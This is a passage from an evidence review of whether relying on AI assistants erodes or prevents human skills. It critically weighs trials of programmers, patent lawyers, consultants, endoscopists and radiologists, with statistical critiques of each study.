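Participants knew a quiz was coming, but they were instructed to work as fast as they could and earned a flat $150. Someone learning Trio for a job would have more reason to pay attention and more than half an hour to learn it.

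In the first pilot study, 35% of the people in the no-AI group used AI anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Researchers who run similar experiments online but can't see participants' screens may have the same problem without knowing it, which would usually make AI look less harmful than it is.

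### Why AI saved so little time

The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). This is odd, because the assistant could have written both programs almost immediately.

The recordings partly explain this. Some people spent up to 11 minutes on their messages to the assistant, and some sent as many as 15 messages. Only a few simply asked for the code and pasted it in.

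The time limit probably also reduced the measured benefit. Four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. Without the limit, the control group's average time would have been longer. In the last pilot, where participants had no hints about basic Python syntax, the AI group was significantly faster. The main trial found a small average saving on two short tasks, for people who often stopped to ask questions, which doesn't establish that AI saves no time on unfamiliar work.

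The design also left out one way AI could help people learn, which is by letting them get through more tasks. In early pilots with five tasks, people with AI got through more of them and so met more of Trio's concepts. Shen and Tamkin cut the number to two, partly to remove this difference. That was sensible for measuring how much people learn from a given task, but at work a programmer who finishes early may move on to another task and learn from that too.

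### Learning from errors

The gap between the groups was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code) and smallest on questions about reading code. The control group also had more practice with errors, encountering a median of three during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group.

Some of these errors taught people how Trio works. In Python, calling an asynchronous function doesn't run it unless the programmer writes "await", and forgetting this produces a warning that the function was never awaited. To fix this, a programmer has to understand how asynchronous functions start, which the quiz tested. With AI, the code usually worked the first time, so many people never saw the warning.

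Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors made the control group better at debugging. This is a good explanation and fits the older research on desirable difficulties. However, they had not planned the comparison by question type in advance, and a 14-question quiz contains only a few questions of each type. Access to AI also changed several things at once, including how much code people wrote themselves. A direct test would give everyone the same assistant and vary only whether it fixed their errors.

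### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they had used it.

| Pattern | People | Quiz score | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
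| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the control group, and the 12 in the last three rows averaged about 33%. These averages don't by themselves show that AI is harmless if people use it thoughtfully, or that half the group caused the whole deficit.

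But people chose how to use the assistant, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so the evidence can't support that conclusion. The people who kept asking AI to fix their code were both the slowest and the lowest-scoring, and a likely reason is that they turned to the assistant because they were already lost. Anthropic also says the patterns don't show cause and effect. The most appealing result, the 86% for people who had AI write the code and then asked about it, comes from two people.

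People who typed out the AI's code by hand did no better on the quiz than people who pasted it, so forcing users to retype an answer is unlikely to teach them much. Of the 25 people whose recordings were available, 21 asked for at least one explanation. These participants were more curious than the Turkish students who mostly asked for answers, but as a group they still learned less than people without AI.

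### Forgone learning, and what coding agents change

This trial measured never-skilling. The participants had never used Trio, so they had no skill with it to lose, and the AI group almost certainly knew more about it after the tasks than before. Shen and Tamkin blur this distinction when they describe the result as an "erosion" of skills. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) goes further, reporting in its subheading that reliance on AI "degrades the abilities of physicians and software engineers". This trial doesn't show that for software engineers. A study of atrophy would have to follow experienced programmers who use AI for months in a language they already know, and compare their unaided debugging with that of similar programmers who don't use AI.

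The assistant in the trial is already outdated. Users had to describe the problem, read the reply and move the code into place. A coding agent can read a whole project, write the program, run it and fix its own errors while the user does something else. The user no longer has to deal with the errors that the control group probably learned from, or spend time working out what to ask.

Shen and Tamkin expect agents to save more time and harm learning more. Their data allow a rough estimate of the harm. If everyone in the AI group had scored 39%, as the four people who delegated everything did, the gap would have been 28 percentage points instead of 17. But four people are a very weak basis for a prediction, and people who choose to delegate everything may differ from the rest.

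There are also reasons to expect less harm, or a different kind. Someone who supervises agents reads a lot of code, and reading code was the skill with the smallest gap in the trial. Programmers can also spend the time they save on one program working on another. And if agents handle Trio reliably, most programmers may not need to know it, just as most don't need to know how a compiler produces machine instructions. The worrying case is when the agent fixes all the easy faults and leaves a person to deal with the rare hard one without the practice that easy faults used to provide, a problem Bainbridge described in control rooms.

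Research on agents is only starting to measure their effects on users. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) notes that earlier studies of expertise mostly measured productivity and quality. In its experiment, workers with different levels of expertise use the same agent on the same realistic task, and the experiment measures both whether they finish and how well they understand the work. The paper also cites a study by Becker and colleagues in which developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Engineers' reports of how AI affects their skills could be just as inaccurate.

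### Pooled results for programming

A single trial with 52 people can't settle the question, but the pooled evidence is less informative than it looks. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies in which a total of 1,069 students, from middle school to university, learned programming with or without AI and then took an exam.

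| Exam conditions | Studies | Effect of AI (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 10 | 0.14 | −0.18 to 0.47 |
| AI not allowed in the exam | 7 | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |
| AI allowed in the exam | 3 | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |

In the three studies in the last row, students who had learned with AI could also use it in the exam, so the overall figure of 0.14 combines performance with and without AI. Whether the exam allowed AI explained about 45% of the variation between studies. The kind of tool, the programming language, the length of the study and the students' level of education explained essentially none of it, although ten studies are too few to rule out an effect.

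The figure to use is therefore −0.06, which is close to zero, but its interval is wide enough to include a moderate harm or a small benefit. The interval also includes the average gain of 0.19 SD that Contractor and Reyes found across subjects, so programming isn't clearly an exception. Only four of the ten studies were experiments, and the others compared groups that may have differed from the start.

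Maier and colleagues finished their search in December 2025, before Shen and Tamkin published. Adding that small trial would pull the unaided result only slightly further below zero. Neither source covers atrophy in professionals, and Maier and colleagues call for long-term studies of deskilling among experienced developers.

They also found that AI raised programmers' output by 0.73 SD in laboratory experiments, but by only 0.19 SD in companies and 0.01 SD in open-source projects. Neither of the last two estimates was distinguishable from zero. The studies go up to 2025, so they mostly cover weaker tools than programmers have now, but employers should still check that AI raises output before accepting less learning in exchange.

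### Three months with patent lawyers

The best trial of working professionals so far is *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026), which studied 133 patent lawyers at 11 US law firms for three months. Two-thirds of them, chosen at random, could use a custom AI drafting assistant from Google, while the rest carried on with their usual tools. The assistant rewrote passages on request, gave feedback from the point of view of an editor or an expert, and searched documents for inconsistencies.

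The lawyers drafted part of a patent for a made-up invention after about ten days and again after about 90. Those in the AI group could use the assistant. At the end, everyone also corrected a faulty patent draft without AI, a task lawyers call redlining. They had to find errors of substance and style, including "patent profanity", words such as "must" and "essential" that can unnecessarily limit what a patent covers.

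Lawyers from a separate firm graded the work without knowing who had used AI. They scored it for accuracy, clarity, completeness, how well it would stand up in court, and how skilfully it kept the claims broad.

| Task | AI available? | Effect of AI access |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, day 10 | Yes, for the AI group | +0.34 SD |
| Drafting, day 90 | Yes, for the AI group | +0.38 SD |
| Redlining, day 90, senior lawyers | No | +0.45 SD |
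| Redlining, day 90, junior lawyers | No | No average gain |

With AI, the junior lawyers' drafts improved more than those of the seniors, who had at least seven years in practice. Without it, only the seniors did better on average than colleagues who had never had the assistant. In Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, Autor and Rodchenko add that juniors who had used AI had more strong scores and more weak ones. Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*. On this view, people need a good understanding of the work before they can learn much from an assistant.

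The overall result suggests that three months of AI drafting did not badly damage lawyers' judgment. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter, reports that the AI group led in redlining by an average of 0.32 SD. If the damage had been serious, that group should have been behind.

### How much the lawyers' results can bear

The contrast between seniors and juniors is based on very few people. Of the 91 lawyers who completed the redlining task, only 24 were juniors, and only seven of those were in the control group, according to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean account of the paper. In a group of seven, one lawyer who happens to score a standard deviation higher raises the average by 0.14 SD.

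The standard error of a difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations, is roughly √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group.

| | With AI | Without AI | Standard error | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors | 45 | 22 | 0.26 SD | ±0.5 SD |
| Juniors | 17 | 7 | 0.45 SD | ±0.9 SD |

If the juniors' average estimated effect was about zero, their true effect could still be a large gain or a large loss. The seniors' gain of 0.45 SD is slightly smaller than its margin of error, although adjusting for firms and graders could make the estimate more precise. The claim that AI helps seniors more than juniors depends on the difference between the two effects. That difference is about 0.45 SD, which is less than its standard error of √(0.26² + 0.45²), or about 0.52 SD. This trial is therefore weak evidence for Autor's description, though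 the description may be right.

The seven-year cut-off contributed to the problem. The researchers had randomised lawyers separately above and below the median experience at each firm, but they analysed the results using this cut-off, which Google's lawyers had recommended as standard in the profession. Splitting the lawyers at the median would have produced groups of more similar size.

The finding that seniors lost no reviewing skill is more reliable. On the simple calculation, the plausible range for the effect on them starts at around −0.1 SD, so any loss over the three months was probably slight. Unequal dropout is unlikely to explain the result, since 31% of the lawyers with AI and 33% of those without it never finished the redlining task.

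It's less clear what the seniors had gained. The faulty draft was AI-generated, and lawyers who had spent three months reading AI suggestions may have become better at spotting the kinds of mistakes AI makes. That would be a useful skill, but a narrower one than legal judgment. The lawyers also had four hours for the final drafting and redlining tasks combined. Those who drafted with AI may have had more time or energy left for redlining, in which case they could have done better without learning anything.

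The trial had no early redlining test either. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the plan registered before the trial, included redlining in both rounds. The researchers could have seen whether the juniors were improving, standing still or getting worse if they had an early score for each lawyer.

Nobody tested whether the lawyers could still draft without AI. Drafting is the skill most likely to have atrophied, because the assistant helped with it. The lawyers probably kept reviewing, since they had to check what the assistant wrote. In terms of the skill-stock model, they may have practiced drafting less while practicing reviewing as much as before, or more.

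Google made the tool, ran and funded the study, and employs all of Autor's co-authors. The participating firms also draft patents for Google. Blind grading makes it unlikely that these ties affected the scores, and a company selling AI would have little reason to promote the finding about juniors. But the results come from a single tool, with training and support that other firms may not provide. Three months also can't show what happens over a career, as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*.

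### Law students

In a trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota, those who had used AI on an early task did better on a later task without it than those who had done the early task unaided. This suggests that beginners can learn from working with AI.

Comparing students' results with AI help and with no help is the right way to test whether AI help is worse than none. But it can't show that AI is better than other kinds of help, such as a good textbook or a supervisor who answers questions. Most junior lawyers have colleagues to ask, and the comparison doesn't test what happens when a firm replaces those conversations with a chatbot.

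The students may also have done better for a reason that wouldn't last. Someone who understands a problem better after working through it with AI has a head start on the next task, even if her general legal reasoning hasn't improved. A test some weeks later, on an unrelated area of law, would show whether the students had gained anything more general. The result is similar to the one at Middlebury, where students with access to AI also did better when they no longer had it.

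### Consultants doing data science

Consultants who used AI for work outside their training kept much less of the benefit. Wiles and colleagues gave data-science tasks to consultants without technical backgrounds. According to Shen and Tamkin's review of earlier research, AI let the consultants do things they otherwise couldn't, but the improvement disappeared when they lost access. Wiles and colleagues compared AI to an "exoskeleton", a powered frame that lets its wearer lift heavy loads without making her stronger.

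Losing the benefit of the tool isn't atrophy. It would be a sign of never-skilling only if similar consultants learned more data science by doing the tasks without AI. That isn't obvious for people with no technical training, many of whom might have got stuck.

An employer who needs only an occasional data analysis may be happy with this arrangement. The risk is that a consultant who couldn't have done the analysis alone will also struggle to notice when AI has chosen the wrong method, and her colleagues won't be able to tell from her polished output.

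### Does prior expertise explain the pattern?

Expertise could explain much of why the senior lawyers gained, the junior lawyers on average didn't, and the consultants kept nothing. An expert can compare an AI suggestion with what she would have written, notice the difference and learn from it, whereas a beginner has nothing to compare it with.

It would also mean that the people who get the most help from AI while using it learn the least from it. The junior lawyers fit this description, and so might new customer-support agents, who also tend to gain more from AI than experienced colleagues do. A manager who looked only at the quality of their work would think they were catching up with those colleagues.

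However, general experience doesn't seem to be enough to protect people who are learning something new. Anthropic describes the programmers in the Trio trial as mostly junior, but more than half of them had at least seven years of coding experience, the same threshold used to class patent lawyers as senior. The AI group averaged lower quiz scores at every level of experience.

The explanation could still hold if the expertise that matters is in the particular task. Everyone in the Trio trial was new to Trio and the consultants were new to data science, while the senior lawyers had been reviewing patents for years. But the Minnesota students are hard to reconcile with this, since they were new to law and still benefited. The Middlebury students also benefited, and most of them were reading about their topics to learn them rather than trying to get a program working under time pressure.

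Another explanation fits the professional trials about as well. People may keep or improve the skills they practise while using AI, and fail to gain those they leave to AI. The senior lawyers were tested on reviewing, which they would do constantly when working with a drafting assistant. The programmers took a quiz that focused on debugging and understanding code, and many of them had not needed to do either while using the assistant. If this explanation is right, expertise matters mainly because experts are more likely to check what AI gives them.

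The two explanations imply different results if senior lawyers had to draft a patent without AI. If expertise protects people, they should draft at least as well as colleagues who never had AI. If skill depends on practice, they should be getting worse at drafting even as they get better at reviewing. Testing this would take a longer trial with more junior lawyers, and a drafting task without AI at the start and the end.

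## Doctors working without AI after using it

Colonoscopy is well suited to testing whether experts become worse at something they used to do alone, because clinics record what each doctor finds and can switch the AI on or off from one day to the next. The trials with lawyers and programmers did not test this. The best-known evidence that AI erodes expert skill comes from four colonoscopy clinics in Poland, though it may have a more ordinary explanation.

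### What the software does

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly draws it back while checking the lining for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the doctor can usually remove them during the procedure. The video runs at 25 to 30 frames a second, and a polyp may be recognisable in only a few frames.

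Detection software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether it is one. The gastroenterologist Rajiv Bhuta told GI & Hepatology News, in an article carried by The Hospitalist, that doctors miss polyps either because they overlook them on the screen or because a fold or poor bowel cleaning hides them. The software can't detect polyps that don't appear in the video.

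The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop or die of bowel cancer after a colonoscopy. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, think this is probably because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. They doubt that finding extra tiny adenomas with software protects patients in the same way. No randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review. If Henry and East are right, ADR is a better guide to patients' risk when doctors work alone than when they have AI.

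### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. From then on, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, at random. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

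The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They had learned to find adenomas long before the software existed, so any loss of skill would be atrophy rather than a failure to learn the skill in the first place.

| Period | Software | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Not yet installed | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
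| After | Off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not shrink the fall. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), which would lower a rate of 28.4% to about 21.5%.

The last row of the table shows that even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had alone a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.80, 0.63 to 1.02). Across all the later procedures, the rate was 24%.

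This fits skill loss and a general decline equally well. If the doctors' skills declined, they may have lost about 6 points of detection, and the software gave them back about 3. If instead the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were in more of a hurry, every rate would have dropped by about 6 points, and the software would again have added 3. Switching the software on and off at random doesn't help to choose between these explanations, because it only compares procedures done after the software arrived. To do so, Budzyń and colleagues would have needed records from the same months at similar clinics without AI.

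### How well the objections hold up

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists four objections to the study: the patients differed before and after, nobody reported how long the doctors spent on the inspection, there were only 19 doctors, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

The most serious problem is that the patients differed. The later patients were slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62), and more of them were men (45%, compared with 38%). Budzyń and colleagues point out that having more men should have raised the ADR, since men have more adenomas. But younger patients have fewer, and the adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from those 60 or over. The researchers also didn't know the reason for the colonoscopy for more than a third of the patients.

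More importantly, Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, even without the first 100 at each centre. People who had been waiting may have been less likely to have adenomas, for reasons that age and sex don't capture. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible source of error.

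The missing inspection times matter because a doctor who draws the camera back faster sees less. If the doctors were hurrying, they would have found fewer adenomas without any loss of skill. Even if the AI had made them hurry, slowing down again would be much easier than relearning how to spot an adenoma. It isn't clear, though, that the doctors were busier overall, since they no longer had screening patients to examine.

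The objection about small numbers is partly right. Each endoscopist did an average of about 42 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 34 after it. With so few procedures, the standard error of one doctor's change in adenoma detection rate is about 10 percentage points, so individual results mean very little. Bhuta said his own rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset. Pooling the doctors' results removes much of this noise, and only four of the doctors improved.

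However, the fall was very uneven. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. If the women's rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have fallen by about 2 points instead of 6. There is no obvious reason why detection software would harm women's skills more than men's, so something particular to these few doctors or their patients seems a more likely explanation.

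The centres also differed a lot.

| Centre | Unaided ADR before | Unaided ADR after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique takes the results to mean that the best performers are at the greatest risk. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. A centre that has an unusually good few months will tend to do worse in the next few, with or without AI. But this can't explain the average fall across all four centres, because they were not chosen for their good figures.

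The objection about other measures is the weakest. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about 20%, which is almost the same proportion as the drop in ADR. The change was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* this is hard to reconcile with real skill loss. But it missed significance because the count varies more from patient to patient.

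Working without AI, doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost exactly the same rate before and after they had used it. They found six cancers before and eight after. Siddique finds this reassuring for patients and notes that large growths are easier to see. But it is only mildly reassuring, because the margin of error is wide enough that detection of advanced adenomas could have fallen by almost half.

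The number of adenomas found per patient fits a change in the patients slightly better than a change in the doctors. Among patients with at least one adenoma, the doctors found an average of 1.91 before and 1.92 after. If they had begun to miss a fifth of all adenomas at random, that average should have fallen, because patients with several adenomas would still have counted towards the ADR but with fewer found. If fewer patients had adenomas, the average could have stayed the same. The margin of error is about 0.35 either way, so this is only weak evidence.

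### Skill or attention

Atrophy would have had to be very fast to produce this result, because the doctors still did almost half of the later colonoscopies without AI. In the skill-stock model, halving an expert's practice for three months lowers her skill from 100 to between 86 and 97, depending on how quickly the skill fades. Detection in Poland fell by about a fifth. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but it would be surprising if doctors with decades of practice had lost so much skill in a few months.

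Budzyń and colleagues suggest a different mechanism, in which doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had detection software, and a mammography experiment in which readers found less when they expected AI support. If this is what happened in Poland, the doctors could still find adenomas but didn't look as hard. That would harm patients as much as a loss of skill would while it lasted, but it might wear off quickly.

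van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, offer a more optimistic explanation they call "skill reallocation". Endoscopists who rely on software to watch the screen may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about the polyps they find. This is possible, but better exposure combined with software ought to have raised detection above its old level on days when the AI was on, and it didn't. They recommend regular practice with the AI off.

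Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". But in a reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, they and Yuichi Mori more accurately described the study as hypothesis-generating and said that better trials must determine whether the effect is genuine.

Mori, the study's senior author, says the results also suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the software's benefit. Across 20 randomised trials, AI raised the ADR by an average of 8.1 points. In The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Mori suggests that the doctors in those trials may have done unusually badly without AI because they were using it the rest of the time.

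A newer study makes it unlikely that this explains the whole benefit. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Researchers compared 42 randomly selected hospitals that received detection devices with 97 control hospitals, so most of the comparison doctors presumably had no AI to become dependent on. The ADR still rose significantly where doctors had the devices, at every skill level.

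### Three years in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for much longer. The centre put detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms from January 2021 to December 2023. The researchers matched patients on their characteristics and analysed 2,356 colonoscopies with the software and 2,356 without. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists did these procedures.

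Okumura and colleagues split the doctors into two groups by whether their ADR before the software arrived was above or below 25%. They then tracked each group with a running total that changes after every procedure, depending on whether the doctor found an adenoma. The slope of the total shows whether detection is improving or getting worse. When working without AI, the doctors who started above 25% continued to improve, and those who started below it neither improved nor declined significantly.

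This is evidence against a large and lasting loss of skill, but it doesn't show that AI taught the better doctors anything. Three years of ordinary practice alone could have improved their detection, and the study had no group of doctors who never used the software. That improvement could also have hidden a small loss caused by AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, calls it the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists, which is too strong a claim for this design. The editorial does mention that some of the researchers had helped develop the software, but it wrongly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, when that study didn't include any.

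Henry and East noticed that the doctors found significantly more advanced growths, including invasive cancers, in the rooms without software, and they suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial polyps. *Reply to Henry and East*, by Okumura and colleagues, reports 31 cancers without software and 16 with it. The cancers averaged about 21 mm across, which is large enough to see without AI, so Okumura and colleagues think the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching had missed.

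That is a reasonable defence of the software, but it means the matching didn't make the groups fully alike. If more patients with serious disease went to the rooms without AI, unaided detection would look better than it should. Such an imbalance could hide a decline in skill only if it grew over the three years.

### A Norwegian trial that removed the software

The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists did a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Before the trial, seven of them had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other six had done more.

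The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of 5 mm or larger. Norway's national registry uses this measure instead of the ADR because it doesn't require a laboratory to examine the polyp.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. When they went back to working without it, their rate was almost the same as before they had used it, after the researchers allowed for differences between doctors (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). The unadjusted rate was higher than before, mostly because the doctors who usually found more polyps did more of the final procedures. Three of the seven doctors did fewer than 30 each in that phase.

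For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), which is compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. A lasting loss of 6 points therefore looks unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a smaller one.

Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided colonoscopies, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A habit of relying on the software might be strongest in doctors who expect to use it again soon, and fade once it is gone for good. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, though their results would look the same if there had never been an effect.

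The Norwegian trial may also have been a weak test of whether experts lose skill, because the experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. Some of them may have largely ignored the AI, in which case losing it shouldn't make them worse. The trial also left out polyps under 5 mm, which could hide a loss of skill, since AI helps most with small polyps. Like the Japanese study, it had no control group that worked without AI throughout.

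Together, these studies make it doubtful that using detection software for a few months or years badly damages an endoscopist's skills. They leave open whether doctors who have AI on some days pay less attention on the days without it. Many clinics may use AI this way. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning some clinics to get the software, as in the veterans' study, and comparing procedures done without it at those clinics with procedures at clinics that never had it.

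### Radiology and other specialties

In a US survey that Lenharo reports, 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI, but there are few direct tests of this outside colonoscopy. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) searched four databases for studies of clinicians who use AI and found only one on their unaided skill afterwards, the Polish study. The search missed the Japanese and Norwegian studies. Most of the other harms the review describes involve automation bias, in which doctors follow wrong advice while using AI. This can happen to someone whose skill is intact.

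Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and place each in a standard category of cancer risk. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
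|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These alarming drops occurred within a single set of mammograms, too short a time for the radiologists to have lost their skill. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, so the experiment shows that bad suggestions can mislead experts, but not how often they do so in hospitals. In another experiment, the same bad advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI, so the problem isn't specific to AI.

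People can be misled when an AI fails to flag something, too. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The lower rate can't be due to skill loss either, because the same people did much better alone. It resembles the inattention that Budzyń and colleagues describe, except that it happened while the AI was on.

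Even doctors trained to use AI can be misled by its errors. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received advice without them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

Repeatedly following wrong advice could still lead to mis-skilling, but none of these experiments later tested the same doctors on new cases without the AI.

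Breast screening may be a good place to look for skill atrophy in future. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the work of reading images by 44%. Radiologists who read fewer images get less practice, but the trial did not measure how well they read without AI afterwards.

There is even less evidence in pathology, where doctors diagnose disease from tissue samples. Sánchez bases the review's main conclusions on nine studies, none of them about pathology. Vicente and Matute's experiments with pictures of tissue produced mis-skilling, but in an artificial task that required no medical training. Pathologists know far more about what they are looking at, which may protect them.

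### Trainees

For trainees, the main worry is never-skilling, which means not developing a skill in the first place. Tsim and colleagues, who take their definition of the term from a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper by Ke and colleagues, describe a junior doctor who had a flawless AI-written patient note but struggled to explain its reasoning. The example shows what never-skilling might look like, but it isn't evidence that she would have understood the case better without AI. Tsim and colleagues propose a theory of how trainees should use AI and don't test what trainees can do without it.

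Tsim and colleagues also cite an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who saw no explanations. They treat this as mis-skilling, which would be right only if the students kept making the same errors on later cases without the explanations. Otherwise, it is another example of people following bad advice.

A missing skill may also turn out not to matter. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying about how younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would deal with complications, since they did not know how to open the abdomen. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it. That depended on the new techniques improving enough to deal with their own failures, and a trainee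 who relies on detection software still needs to notice what it misses.

The best direct evidence is from the less experienced doctors in Norway, but it is hard to interpret. Their unaided detection barely changed between the first phase and the last, even though an average of about 17 months passed between their procedures in the two phases. If doctors at this stage normally improve over that time, the lack of improvement could be a sign of never-skilling. But Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection levelled off after their first 300 colonoscopies, so some of these doctors may have had little room to improve. A control group of similar doctors without AI would have shown how much improvement to expect.

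Two other studies suggest that AI can help. A retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues (2025), which Okumura and colleagues cite in their reply, reported that using detection software during initial training improved trainees' later colonoscopies, but it compared past groups of trainees, whose ability or teaching may have differed. The dental students in Huang and colleagues' randomised trial also did better with ChatGPT, but they used it to study, which is quite different from watching AI find a patient's problem.

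The evidence so far doesn't establish never-skilling in medical training, and it comes mostly from doctors who had already learned the basics. Researchers could test for it better by randomly assigning people who have never done a colonoscopy to learn with or without detection software. Both groups would do the same number of procedures under the same supervision, and researchers would then compare how many adenomas each group finds without the software.

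## Large records of students and workers before and after AI

The Polish colonoscopy study had no control group without AI. In three studies of much larger sets of records, two of students and one of office workers, researchers constructed such a group, although nobody had assigned AI at random.

### Word problems and graph problems

Researchers can compare tasks that AI does easily with tasks it does badly. Suppose students used to spend ten minutes on a word problem, which AI does easily, and ten on a graph problem, which it does badly. A few years later they spend seven and nine. Whatever sped up the graph problems, such as a faster website, probably sped up the word problems by about the same proportion. Relative to the time spent on graph problems, the time spent on word problems fell by 22%, and AI may explain that fall. This method works only if the two times would have changed by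 the same proportion without AI, so researchers check whether they did before AI arrived.

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 3.2 million records from ALEKS, a maths programme that picks problems to suit each student. The records run from 2015 to 2025 and cover courses from Grade 5 to college algebra. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds. Graph problems were much harder to give to a chatbot because students had to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. ALEKS added no AI tutor in this period, so any change came from outside tools.

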